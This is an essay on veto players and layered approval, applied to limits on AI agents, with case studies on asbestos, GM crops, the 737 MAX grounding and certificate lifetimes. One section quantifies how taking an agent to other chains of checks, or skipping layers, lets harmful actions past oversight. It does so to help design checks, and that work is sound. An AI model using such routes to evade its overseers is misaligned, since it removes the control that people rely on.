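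The second model has no final period. Each year the parties divide a budget of 1, and one group needs the money most. Every party gains a further 0.4 if that group receives all of it, but the party that makes the proposal may prefer to take the money for itself. Suppose that doing so ends cooperation for good and each party loses 0.25 in future benefits. The proposer then has to pay every other veto player 0.25 for its consent. With two veto players, the proposer keeps 0.75 by taking the money, compared with 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 from cooperating, so it takes the money. With three, it would keep only 0.5, so it cooperates and the money goes to the group that needs it most each year.

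The economists also looked for the trade-off in data from many countries. After allowing for income, region and legal tradition, they found that countries with more veto players were no worse at adapting their policies, and that countries with more stable policies did not adapt less. Chile, for example, has had more credible policies than Argentina and has also adjusted them better after shocks. These comparisons are evidence against a general rule that vetoes prevent adaptation, but they do not show that repeated bargaining explains the results.

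Lindvall's research on employment policy in four European democracies bears more directly on the mechanism. As *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* recounts, he argues that a coalition's capacity for reform depends on whether its parties can commit to a package of policies, not on how many parties there are. Overseers of AI might cooperate like this if they dealt with one another regularly and expected to remain overseers. A company that may soon leave the market, or a government close to an election, has less reason to give something up now in return for a favour later.

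### How fast can they act?

A country can pass many laws in a decade and still respond slowly to an emergency. Most of these studies count laws per year or per government, or compare budgets from one year to the next, so they don't show whether a response took a week or ten months.

Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced about 26% more reform measures in years when the economy shrank, which suggests that crises prompt action. But this is an average over all governments, so it does not show whether divided coalitions reacted as strongly as united ones, or how long either took.

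Däubler directly measured how long bills took to become law or fail after they were introduced. He followed 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and other social entitlements, introduced in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. He separated bills that the cabinet introduced from those that members of the governing parties introduced on their own initiative.

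The theory worked well for the members' bills. They took longer to pass and were less likely to succeed when the government had more parties or the parties were further apart. A second chamber delayed these bills only when the opposition controlled it and its consent was compulsory. None of these conditions had a measurable effect on cabinet bills, about 96% of which became law.

The likely explanation is that cabinets resolve their disagreements before they introduce a bill. Däubler measures time from the day of introduction, which leaves out months of earlier negotiation between coalition partners and any proposal they could not agree to introduce. Vetoes may therefore cause much of their delay before a bill is introduced. In an emergency, the interval that matters runs from the first warning to the day a rule takes effect. Däubler's data cover only the parliamentary part of that interval,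 for mostly routine bills.

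## Does it matter what applies when nobody agrees?

The reversion rule is the rule that applies between the first warning about a danger and the day a new rule takes effect, and it continues to apply if the veto players never agree. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, takes the term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom and complains that theorists of unanimity had generally neglected the idea. They favoured unanimity because a change that everyone accepts should leave nobody worse off. Scharpf points out that they assumed that, without an agreement, there would be no common rule and everyone would stay free to act alone.

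In the earlier example, three veto players at 3, 6 and 9 could replace a rule at 2 only with one between 2 and 4. Suppose instead that the current law lapses at the end of the year and, unless the three agree on a replacement, the rule becomes 10, which requires a person to approve every action. The player at 9 accepts only rules between 8 and 10, and the other two prefer any of those to 10, so the replacement lies in that range. The limit is more than twice as strict as before, although the players and their vetoes are the same.

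The European Community's farm policy worked under both kinds of reversion rule. It guaranteed farmers high prices, they produced huge surpluses, and the Community paid to store and dispose of them. Reform needed unanimous agreement, and without it the subsidies continued, so the countries that gained from them could wait. By 1984, however, the Community was running out of money, and raising more from its members also needed unanimity. If the governments failed to agree, the budget would run out. Britain and West Germany, which paid in more than they got back, could now refuse to provide more money, and that spring the governments accepted quotas on milk. Scharpf thought the deal was weak because it left farmers with reasons to overproduce.

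### The joint-decision trap

Parties that set up a joint system usually all expect to gain, because those that don't can stay out or demand compensation for joining. But once there is a common policy and no practical way to leave, the policy continues if members can't agree to change it, even when circumstances have changed so much that it no longer serves its original purpose. A single member that still likes the policy can block any change. Scharpf first identified this trap in West Germany, where the federal government and the states (*Länder*) had jointly planned and paid for university buildings, regional aid and farm modernisation since 1969.

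Scharpf calls such systems "doubly vulnerable" because their members may fail to agree and may also have lost the power to act alone. The second danger is greatest in a common market, where a country that could set its own product rules might use them to keep out its neighbours' goods. To prevent this, the members give up some of their freedom to regulate, even on problems for which they have no common policy yet. Scharpf judged that moving powers over pollution and consumer protection to the European level had mainly frustrated governments that wanted to do more. A large joint system may then cope worse than a small country acting alone.

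Scharpf (2016), in *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule*, finds both dangers in today's European Union. The European Court of Justice treats the free movement of goods, services, capital and workers as rights that companies can enforce against national laws. In several decisions in 2007 and 2008, it put the freedom to provide services ahead of national wage rules and collective bargaining. Governments lose options this way one lawsuit at a time, and any European law to replace those options must get past many vetoes.

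The Court has also made agreement easier by changing what happened when governments failed to agree. Its *Cassis* decision led towards "mutual recognition", under which a country must generally admit goods lawfully sold in another member country. Governments that had been content with deadlock now risked having judges open their markets to goods made to other countries' standards. Scharpf recounts that even reluctant governments came to prefer common minimum standards. This helped bring about the Single European Act, and many European laws on product safety and consumer protection followed.

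Joint systems do not always deadlock. *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?* (Scharpf, 2005) describes a dense network of committees in post-war Germany that usually found a compromise, sometimes with a federal payment to the most reluctant state. The *Länder* (states) carry out most federal laws, so they have a reason to shape those laws and little reason to block them. The system became a trap mainly when the national opposition controlled the second chamber and stood to gain from the government's failure. Reforming the system proved just as hard. A commission that began work in 2003 agreed on about 80% of the issues it discussed, but the heads of the state governments refused to adopt any of the agreed changes because of a dispute over the remaining issues, mainly education.

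For AI agents, the first danger exists wherever several parties must consent to a limit. The second depends on whether each layer of oversight keeps its own powers until they agree. A marketplace that can close agents' accounts can keep doing so while legislators argue, but a state that national law has barred from regulating AI has to wait.

### How a permissive default hardens

Under a permissive default, agents may do more and more as their abilities grow. Suppose a bank's regulator allowed agents to "manage a customer's account" when the best agents could only report a balance and pay a bill. The same words cover much more once agents can negotiate a loan. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, calls this "drift", meaning a change in a policy's effects without any significant change in the policy itself.

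Hacker's main point is that drift often has defenders. Suppose the three players settled on a rule at 5, and agents then become so capable that the same text works like a rule at 4. The players at 6 and 9 want to restore the original strictness, but the player at 3 refuses because the rule is now closer to its ideal. If the drift continues to 3, that player gets the rule it wanted without having proposed anything. Blocking an update also attracts less attention than repealing a popular protection.

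Hacker's example is a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A clause that hardly anyone noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid claims directly instead of buying insurance. At the time, most plans went through insurers who pooled the risks of many firms. Companies then rushed to set up exempt plans, and the exemption increasingly obstructed state attempts to extend health coverage. After that, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which Hacker says they did with relative ease.

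Drift can also help reformers. If the rule that began at 5 keeps weakening until it works like a rule at 1, even the player at 3 wants it stricter, and anything between 1 and 5 can pass. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, followed four American policies over long periods and found that the people who lose from drift organise, often in new groups with no attachment to the original law. Drift eventually led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance, where the losers had to look for ways around a law they could not change, usually in places where their opponents had no veto. These workarounds tended to create new problems.

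Drift therefore can't make a permissive default permanent unless the players' positions change too, and dependence on the default can change them. Suppose that, by the time the rule works like a rule at 1, many firms have built their business on unsupervised agents, and the government that was at 3 has shifted to 1.5 to protect them. The range of possible rules shrinks from (1,5) to (1,2). Hacker expects a policy to last when it encourages large organisations with high set-up costs, or when people base long-term decisions on it. Both could happen quickly with a technology that companies build into their daily work.

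Uncertainty is a further obstacle, even for a limit that would help most of those affected. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show this with an example about trade, which works equally well for a rule on agents. Let 100 firms vote on making every agent prove its identity. Forty firms know that they will each gain 20. Of the other sixty, 20 will gain 20 and 40 will lose 20, but none of the sixty knows which group it will be in. Each of them expects

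(20 × 20 − 40 × 20) / 60 ≈ −6.7

and votes against. The proposal loses by 60 votes to 40, although 60 firms would have gained and the total benefit is 400. The firms are not irrational or unusually afraid of risk, and they all know that a majority would be glad of the rule afterwards.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to approve a change that turns out to hurt most of them. They can repeal it once they see its effects, but if they reject a good change, they never find out how it would have worked. This difference favours the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik think it explains why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their countries to trade, but became its firmest supporters after authoritarian governments imposed it.

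Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, shows that uncertainty does not always bias voters against reform. If all voters are equally uncertain, they reject only changes that would reduce total income. Uncertainty can also help a reform pass when people who will lose a little believe they may be among the few who will gain a lot. Once it has passed, some workers move into the industries that benefit and vote to keep it, including some who would have opposed it had they known how they would fare. Ciccone's argument is about reforms, but people adapt to a permissive rule in the same way. This suggests that the absence of a limit on agents is gaining defenders now, and that a limit would also gain them once in force.

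### Refusing a limit that everyone wants

The players may fail to adopt a limit even when all of them currently want it. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, begin with an example from public spending. In a recession, every party may want to spend more, but conservatives may still refuse because they expect the left to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. In a boom, the left may refuse cuts it would otherwise accept because it expects conservatives to veto a later increase.

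Suppose a serious incident makes a ban on payments by AI agents worth 2 to a finance ministry this year. In each of the next three years, the ban would be worth −1 to the ministry, but a consumer regulator would refuse to lift it. The ministry would agree to a one-year ban, which is worth 2. A ban that lasts until both bodies consent to end it is worth 2 − 3 = −1 over the four years, so the ministry would veto it, even though it wants a ban today as much as the regulator does. An expiry date would remove this reason for the veto.

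In Dziuda and Loeper's model, two players choose between two policies, and last period's policy continues unless both agree to change it. Events shift both players' preferences in the same direction. In one numerical example, both prefer the same policy on average, one strongly and the other slightly. They want different policies 34% of the time but vote for different ones 77% of the time. The policy in force matters later only in periods when the players disagree, so each tries to keep in place the one it will want then. This makes deadlock more likely, which gives both players more reason to vote this way.

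The effect can grow very fast. If the second player likes the shared favourite slightly more, the players' wishes differ 30% of the time instead of 34%, but in the model their votes differ only about 38% of the time, half as often as before. The published version, *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), shows that even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

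Requiring more consents makes policy harder to change in two ways. More players have to agree, as in Tsebelis's model, and each votes more defensively because it expects more deadlock. Under simple majority rule, this defensiveness disappears because the deciding voter can change the policy back at any time.

Making limits on agents easy to add and hard to remove could result in fewer limits. Dziuda and Loeper show that a voting rule tilted towards one policy can lead to less of it. Players who expect to want the other policy later resist the switch to the favoured one more strongly, because they know it will be hard to reverse. Dziuda and Loeper suspect that American budget rules, which require more votes to raise a deficit than to cut one, may hinder deficit reduction for this reason.

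All of this is theory, and it assumes that no player can offer compensation or make a binding promise to lift the limit later. If players can do either, they have less to fear from a limit that suits them only for now.

### Chemicals that were already on sale

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally let about 62,000 substances already in commerce stay on sale by default. To restrict one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome rule that would address that risk.

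In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Without finding asbestos safe, the judges objected that the EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation and had not properly weighed the measures in between. They let the ban stand for new uses and for products no longer in production, so it no longer covered the products that companies were still selling.

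Changing the legal test took an Act of Congress. The Senate passed an asbestos ban without dissent in 2007, but the House never did, and Congress did not drop the "least burdensome" requirement until 2016. The EPA issued a new ban in March 2024, 33 years after its defeat in court. According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), the ban covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos, in products such as gaskets, brakes and chlorine-plant filters, and phases them out over months to years. The EPA began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but gave up the attempt that July.

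The new ban then went before the same court as the old one. Chemical companies' associations argued that it went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had properly established standing, which required showing that the rule injured them or their members in a way the court could remedy (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not consider whether the EPA had justified the ban. By then the ban was in force, so the dismissal left it in place, along with the gaps that the union and the health groups wanted to close.

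About nine weeks earlier, on September 15, the same court overturned the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses. Companies no longer had to obey any of its prohibitions or exposure limits, according to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. When a court strikes down a limit under a permissive default, the activity becomes lawful again while the agency starts over. The asbestos ban may have survived because its opponents' paperwork was poor, since the court never ruled on its merits.

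Asbestos went out of general use despite the 33-year delay in banning it. American consumption had fallen by more than 99% from its 1973 peak, largely because companies feared lawsuits. Gelman traces the modern litigation to a Fifth Circuit decision that year in favour of an insulation worker. Injured workers could sue without waiting for Congress or the EPA to act. The lack of a ban mattered most for the few industries that still used asbestos.

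The European Union once had a similar default. It let more than 100,000 substances already on the market by 1981 stay there, and required systematic testing only of newer ones. REACH, the chemicals regulation that took effect in 2007, required companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data, by deadlines that ended in 2018, or stop selling it. For certain very hazardous substances, it also sets a date after which nobody may use them without an authorisation. Delay no longer favours sellers as it once did, because they can't stay on the market by doing nothing.

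REACH is only partly a prohibitive default. Registering a substance does not mean that anyone has approved it, and officials must still agree to put a substance on the list of those that require authorisation. Most other restrictions also need a positive decision. But the EU did replace a long-standing permissive default, through a legislative process that itself had many vetoes.

Asbestos also complicates the contrast, because Europe banned it without REACH. A 1999 directive required every member country to prohibit the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos by January 2005, except in some chlorine plants. Most members had already banned asbestos themselves, so the common ban changed little. Because they had kept the power to act alone, they avoided the second of Scharpf's dangers.

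### Crops that needed permission

Under a 1990 European directive, by contrast, nobody could sell a genetically modified crop in the Community without approval. A company applied in one country, whose authorities assessed the crop. If another country objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, put a proposal to a committee of national officials and then, if they did not support it, to the Council of Ministers. Approval at either stage required a qualified majority, 62 of the 87 votes once the Union had fifteen members.

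Approvals stopped after 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. Together they had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority.

Under the directive, this should not have stopped approvals, because the Commission had to adopt its own proposal if the Council failed to act within three months. The Commission had approved a type of maize this way in January 1997, although most governments had not supported it. There were thus two reversion rules: a crop stayed off the market if no decision was made, but a deadlocked vote led to approval.

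Opponents of the crops prevailed because applications stopped reaching a deadlocked vote. The Commission stopped pushing its proposals through the final stages, and some national authorities held applications back. France withheld the last formal consent from two kinds of oilseed rape that the Commission had already approved. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina found that the EU had operated a general moratorium, which no law had declared, from June 1999 until at least August 2003.

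The rules on labelling and tracing took effect in April 2004. On May 19, after the Council had again failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for sale as food. The stoppage ended because the Commission was again willing to use its power to decide when the Council was deadlocked.

### Do public attitudes explain the difference?

Many Europeans distrusted genetically modified food, especially after "mad cow" disease damaged their faith in food regulators. A sceptic could say that, whatever the default, this distrust would have led to Europe's moratorium and Americans would have accepted the crops.

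Attitudes explain why five governments wanted to block the crops, but not why five were enough to do so. If the crops had been legal unless the Council banned them, the five would have needed 62 votes for a ban, and they had 30. The timing also counts against the sceptic's view, because the Community began requiring approval in 1990, several years before public opposition peaked.

Crops the EU had approved before the stoppage make a better comparison, because they faced the same public and the same governments. Those crops stayed legal, and Spanish farmers kept planting insect-resistant maize while similar products waited for a decision. To keep out an approved crop, a government had to invoke a special safeguard clause and defend its ban with evidence, whereas it could keep out a new crop just by helping to prevent a decision.

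American attitudes don't explain the history of asbestos well either. Probably few people wanted more of it by 2007, when no senator objected to a ban, but the remaining uses stayed legal for another 17 years.

Defaults do not decide everything. Europe and the United States both allowed asbestos by default, but Europe's deadline for a ban came 19 years before the American rule. Europe prohibits both importing and planting modified crops by default, yet since approvals resumed in 2004, almost all have been for import and very few for planting. A default determines which side has to assemble the votes, but whether that side can do so depends on what governments and their voters want. For most new limits on AI agents, the side asking for the limit has to assemble the votes.

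## When can one layer stop an action on its own?

A layer with a veto over an action can refuse it without gathering votes, but its refusal may not stop the action. One refusal is enough if the AI agent needs permission from every layer, but if permission from any one layer is sufficient, all of them have to refuse.

Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares these two arrangements for companies choosing among investment projects. Its checkers all want to accept good projects and reject bad ones, but they make mistakes, and they tell each other only whether they approve. They disagree because each sees only part of the evidence, whereas Tsebelis's veto players disagree because they want different things.

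### Joint approval and single approval

Let *p* be the chance that one layer approves an action, and assume that the layers judge independently. If all *n* layers must approve, the action passes with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If any one approval is enough, the action fails only when every layer refuses, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz compare the first arrangement to circuit components in series and the second to components in parallel.

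Take three layers that check what agents propose to do. Each approves 90% of good actions and 30% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 90% | 30% |
| Three layers, all must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three layers, any two must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three layers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Joint approval stops almost all the bad actions, but it also stops more than a quarter of the good ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm they do. Let α be the share of proposed actions that are good, *x*₁ the benefit of a good action and *x*₂ the harm from a bad one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that a layer approves a good action and a bad one. Joint approval is better than single approval when

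(1 − α) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > α *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

Sah and Stiglitz explain this condition through split decisions. With two layers, the choice of arrangement matters only when one layer approves an action and the other refuses it. If the actions they disagree about do more harm than good overall, it is better to stop them all, as joint approval does. The same condition holds for three layers.

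Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions, of which 900 are good. Replacing single approval with joint approval stops 63 more of the bad actions and 243 more of the good ones. The change is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about 3.9 times as much harm as a good action does good. That is probably not the case for an agent that orders office supplies, but it almost certainly is for one that can switch off part of a power grid.

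Each extra layer is harder to justify than the one before. A fourth layer with a veto would catch about two more bad actions out of the 100 and block about 66 more good ones, so it is worth adding only if a bad action does at least 35 times as much harm as a good one does good. Requiring all three layers to approve, instead of any two, is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 12. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also count the cost of checking and find that a chain of approvals should be shorter when each check costs more or when more proposals are good. Having each layer wait for the one before also causes the longest delays.

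### Going around a refusal

A refusal has less effect if there is another route. A company whose agent fails the checks of one model host, developer and platform might take it to a second host, with a different developer and platform. If there are *m* separate chains of *n* layers, and approval by any one chain is enough, an action passes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>.

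With two chains of three layers, 5.3% of bad actions pass, about twice as many as with one chain. Someone who can try ten chains will get a bad action through 24% of the time, even though each chain stops more than 97% of the bad actions that reach it. Skipping layers is worse, because if an agent can skip two of the three, the remaining one lets through 30% of bad actions.

Sah and Stiglitz regard alternative routes as an advantage. They liken separate chains to a market economy, where an inventor turned down by one company can go to another. Adding the second chain raises the share of good actions that pass from 72.9% to 92.7%. Two chains of three layers therefore pass more good actions than a single layer does, and far fewer bad ones.

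In the example of 1,000 actions, the second chain lets through about 178 more good actions and fewer than three more bad ones. It does more good than harm unless the harm from a bad action is at least 68 times the benefit from a good one. So bypass is mainly a problem for actions that could do very great harm, and for those it can undo much of what the layers achieve.

### Checks with the same blind spot

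These figures all assume that the layers make mistakes independently. In practice, several layers may rely on the same test or the same developer's report. Suppose that 10% of bad actions are of a kind that no layer can recognise, and that each layer still approves 30% of bad actions overall. Three layers in a row then let through 11% of bad actions instead of 2.7%. Adding seven more layers reduces this only to 10%, because no layer can recognise the remaining actions.

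A common-mode failure is a fault that disables every backup at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems so that the pilots could still steer if one or two failed. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the aircraft lost the fluid from all three systems.

A check that shares the others' blind spot resembles an absorbed veto player, because neither blocks anything that the existing bodies would have let through. The difference is that absorption depends on a body's aims, while a blind spot depends on its evidence. A safety institute might want exactly the same limits as the national regulator but run its own tests. It would then be absorbed as a veto player over rules and make a new limit no harder to pass, but it could still catch many harmful actions that the regulator missed.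 The best body to add is therefore one with similar aims and different evidence, because different aims make rules harder to change and a body that relies on the same evidence catches few additional mistakes.

### When checkers rely on each other

Adding a check can also change how carefully the other checkers work, and some of this change is reasonable. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that a checker whose approval is final should set a stricter standard than one whose approvals someone else will review. A checker that knows two others will look at the same action therefore has good reason to let doubtful cases through.

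After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that additional guards could make a plant less secure. A new guard might be working with terrorists, which is a common-mode failure. Guards might also shirk because they expect their colleagues to respond, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

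*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) gives the numbers behind Sagan's example of shirking. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each further guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, four stop 76%, and six stop none because nobody is making any effort.

Bunn objects that the result depends on an assumption that no public evidence supports. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards stop about 92% of attacks, and further guards lower this only slowly. If the reduction is 5%, protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there. More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A simulation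 in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three arguments. In the simulation, common-mode failures made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse.

Shirking would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of having three layers check agents. Each layer would have to approve 67% of bad actions, up from 30%, for the three together to let through as many as one careful layer. Milder shirking would still let more bad actions through. If each layer approved 50%, the share that gets past all three would rise from 2.7% to 12.5%. Bunn recommends measuring the effect of shirking with mock attacks, which nuclear plants already carry out. An overseer of agents could similarly submit bad actions on purpose and count how many each layer stops.

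### Acting alone and being wrong

Even careful, well-meaning bodies make serious mistakes when any one of them can act alone. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several actors who care only about the common good each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their own estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead.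 The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The calculation is the same as Sah and Stiglitz's for single approval.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If the initiative is worth +1 and any of five actors can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that many vetoes serve national interests, but suggest that others reflect honest disagreement about what would do the most good.

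One recommendation is that an actor about to block something alone should imagine that all the others have approved it, and ask whether its own evidence is still strong enough. This is good advice if the others have examined the matter themselves. But if they all relied on one report, the lone objector learns little more from their agreement than from the report itself.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that history supports a general rule against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. Much scientific progress also came from people who ignored their contemporaries. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, stresses this concession. Bostrom and colleagues caution, however, that successes may be easier to remember than failures.

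The case against acting alone is stronger for releasing something than for blocking it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse does more damage when an action is irreversible. Nobody could undo Austin's release of rabbits, but a regulator that wrongly stops an agent can usually let it run the next day. This difference disappears when the delay does lasting harm, as it may if the agent was about to fix a security flaw.

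### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In international aviation, many bodies can veto the same action. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every country controls its own airspace, so its aviation authority can ban a type of aircraft from flying there without asking anyone else.

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

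China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on March 11. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, told other countries that the MAX was still airworthy. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union closed their airspace to it on March 12, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada followed on the morning of March 13, and the FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon. Nearly all the world's 737 MAXs had stopped flying within three days of the crash, although no international body had voted on it.

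The last step, the FAA's own ban, is the hardest to interpret. By March 13 the FAA was almost alone in allowing the aircraft to fly, and pressure from abroad may have influenced it. But the FAA said that it had acted on new evidence from the crash site and on satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. Canada had cited similar satellite data a few hours earlier. Other countries' bans could not on their own have stopped flights within the United States, where American airlines had about 70 of the aircraft.

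Each authority also decided for itself when to let the MAX return. The FAA lifted its order on November 18, 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. Canada reopened its airspace on January 20, 2021, and the European Union on January 27. Both required a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning, which the FAA did not require. Australia followed in February and India in August. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. The grounding had spread worldwide in days, but the return took more than two years because an airline needed the consent of every country on a route.

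Requiring joint approval needlessly prolonged the MAX's return to service if the FAA was right to clear it in November 2020, but the other authorities' separate reviews protected their passengers if the FAA was wrong. The MAX has not had another crash caused by MCAS, which suggests that the changes worked. But the later reviews added their own requirements, so we can't tell whether the FAA's requirements alone would have been enough.

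The approvals before the crashes are a clearer case of a shared blind spot. Dozens of countries had allowed the MAX to fly, but most had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, and the FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The aircraft had passed many checks, but nearly all of them depended on Boeing's analysis.

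Any country could have closed its airspace to the MAX after the first crash, but these vetoes also went unused for more than four months, until the second crash. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

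### Shorter certificates for websites

Website security offers a test with recorded votes. A secure website presents a certificate to each visitor's browser, a digital document that confirms who controls the address. Companies called issuers sell or give away these certificates. A browser accepts a certificate only if its issuer is on a list controlled by the maker of the browser or the device. Issuers and browser makers agree on common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum.

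In 2019 a certificate could last up to 825 days. If an issuer made a mistake or a thief obtained a site's secret key, the certificate might remain usable until it expired, because the methods for cancelling certificates early worked badly. Issuers could also reuse a check of a site's identity for up to 825 days before issuing another 825-day certificate, so a faulty practice could take four and a half years to disappear. Google proposed cutting both periods to about a year from April 2020, and Apple and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, supported the proposal.

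A change to the common rules needs the votes of two-thirds of the issuers and more than half of the browser makers, not counting abstentions. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser makers that voted were in favour. The proposal still failed, because only 11 issuers voted yes and 20 voted no, when it needed 21 in favour. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained why Entrust, an issuer, voted no. He called the security problems hypothetical and cited a survey by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81% of the customers who replied opposed the change. Some 70% had no automatic way to replace certificates, so they would have to replace them by hand twice as often. Helme, in *Ballot SC22*, recalls that Let's Encrypt was the only issuer to support an earlier proposal for one-year certificates, which also failed.

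Apple then acted alone, announcing at a Forum meeting in Bratislava in February 2020 that its products would reject any certificate issued from September 1 that lasted more than 398 days. It repeated this in a message of March 3, which Santoni (2020) quotes in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*. According to a message in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, Apple would also treat longer certificates as a breach of its policy and could stop trusting the issuer altogether.

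By July 9, Mozilla (2020), which makes the Firefox browser, had asked every issuer on its list what it planned to do, and all intended to comply. Mozilla planned to adopt the limit even if the Forum did not. A week later the Forum voted again, and 15 issuers voted yes, 4 voted no and 1 abstained. No browser maker was opposed (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC031*, 2020).

Of the 20 issuers that voted no in 2019, seven voted yes in 2020, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. Apple had changed what would happen if the vote failed, which probably explains the shift better than a new preference for shorter certificates after only ten months. In 2019 a no vote kept the 825-day limit, but in 2020 it could only leave issuers to follow each browser maker's separate rules. The second ballot also brought other browser requirements into the common rules, so a yes vote was not purely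 a vote for the shorter limit.

The failed vote of 2019 therefore delayed the limit by only five months, from April to September 2020. Later events suggest that Apple's move had a lasting effect. In April 2025 the Forum approved a further proposal from Apple to reduce the maximum in steps to 47 days, and Sectigo's *Root Causes 486* (2025) describes the vote as overwhelmingly positive. The issuer SSL.com has limited its certificates to 198 days since March 2026, and *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* dates the final step to March 2029.

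But the other browser makers had all voted for the same limit in 2019, so an issuer that defied Apple could expect little help from them. The case shows that one layer can overcome opposition from another kind of layer, the issuers, but not that Apple could have imposed a limit that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla opposed.

### What a lone stop needs

Apple could act alone because websites could not avoid its browser, Safari. Safari had only about 18% of the market, according to Helme in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, but few websites would accept showing an error message to 18% of their visitors. A certificate is therefore of little use unless every major browser accepts it, which makes browsers like layers that must all approve an action. Approval from one issuer is enough, because a website can get its certificate from any of them. If an issuer with 18% of the market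 had refused to sell long certificates, its customers could have bought them elsewhere.

Aviation authorities are unavoidable in the same way, but only within their own borders. A flight from Toronto to New York needs the consent of both Canada and the United States, while a flight from Chicago to Dallas needs only that of the United States. Whether an AI agent can avoid an overseer likewise depends on the action. If nearly every online shop takes payments through one network, that network can stop an agent from buying things. But a company that rents out computers can't stop a model from running if other companies are willing to run it.

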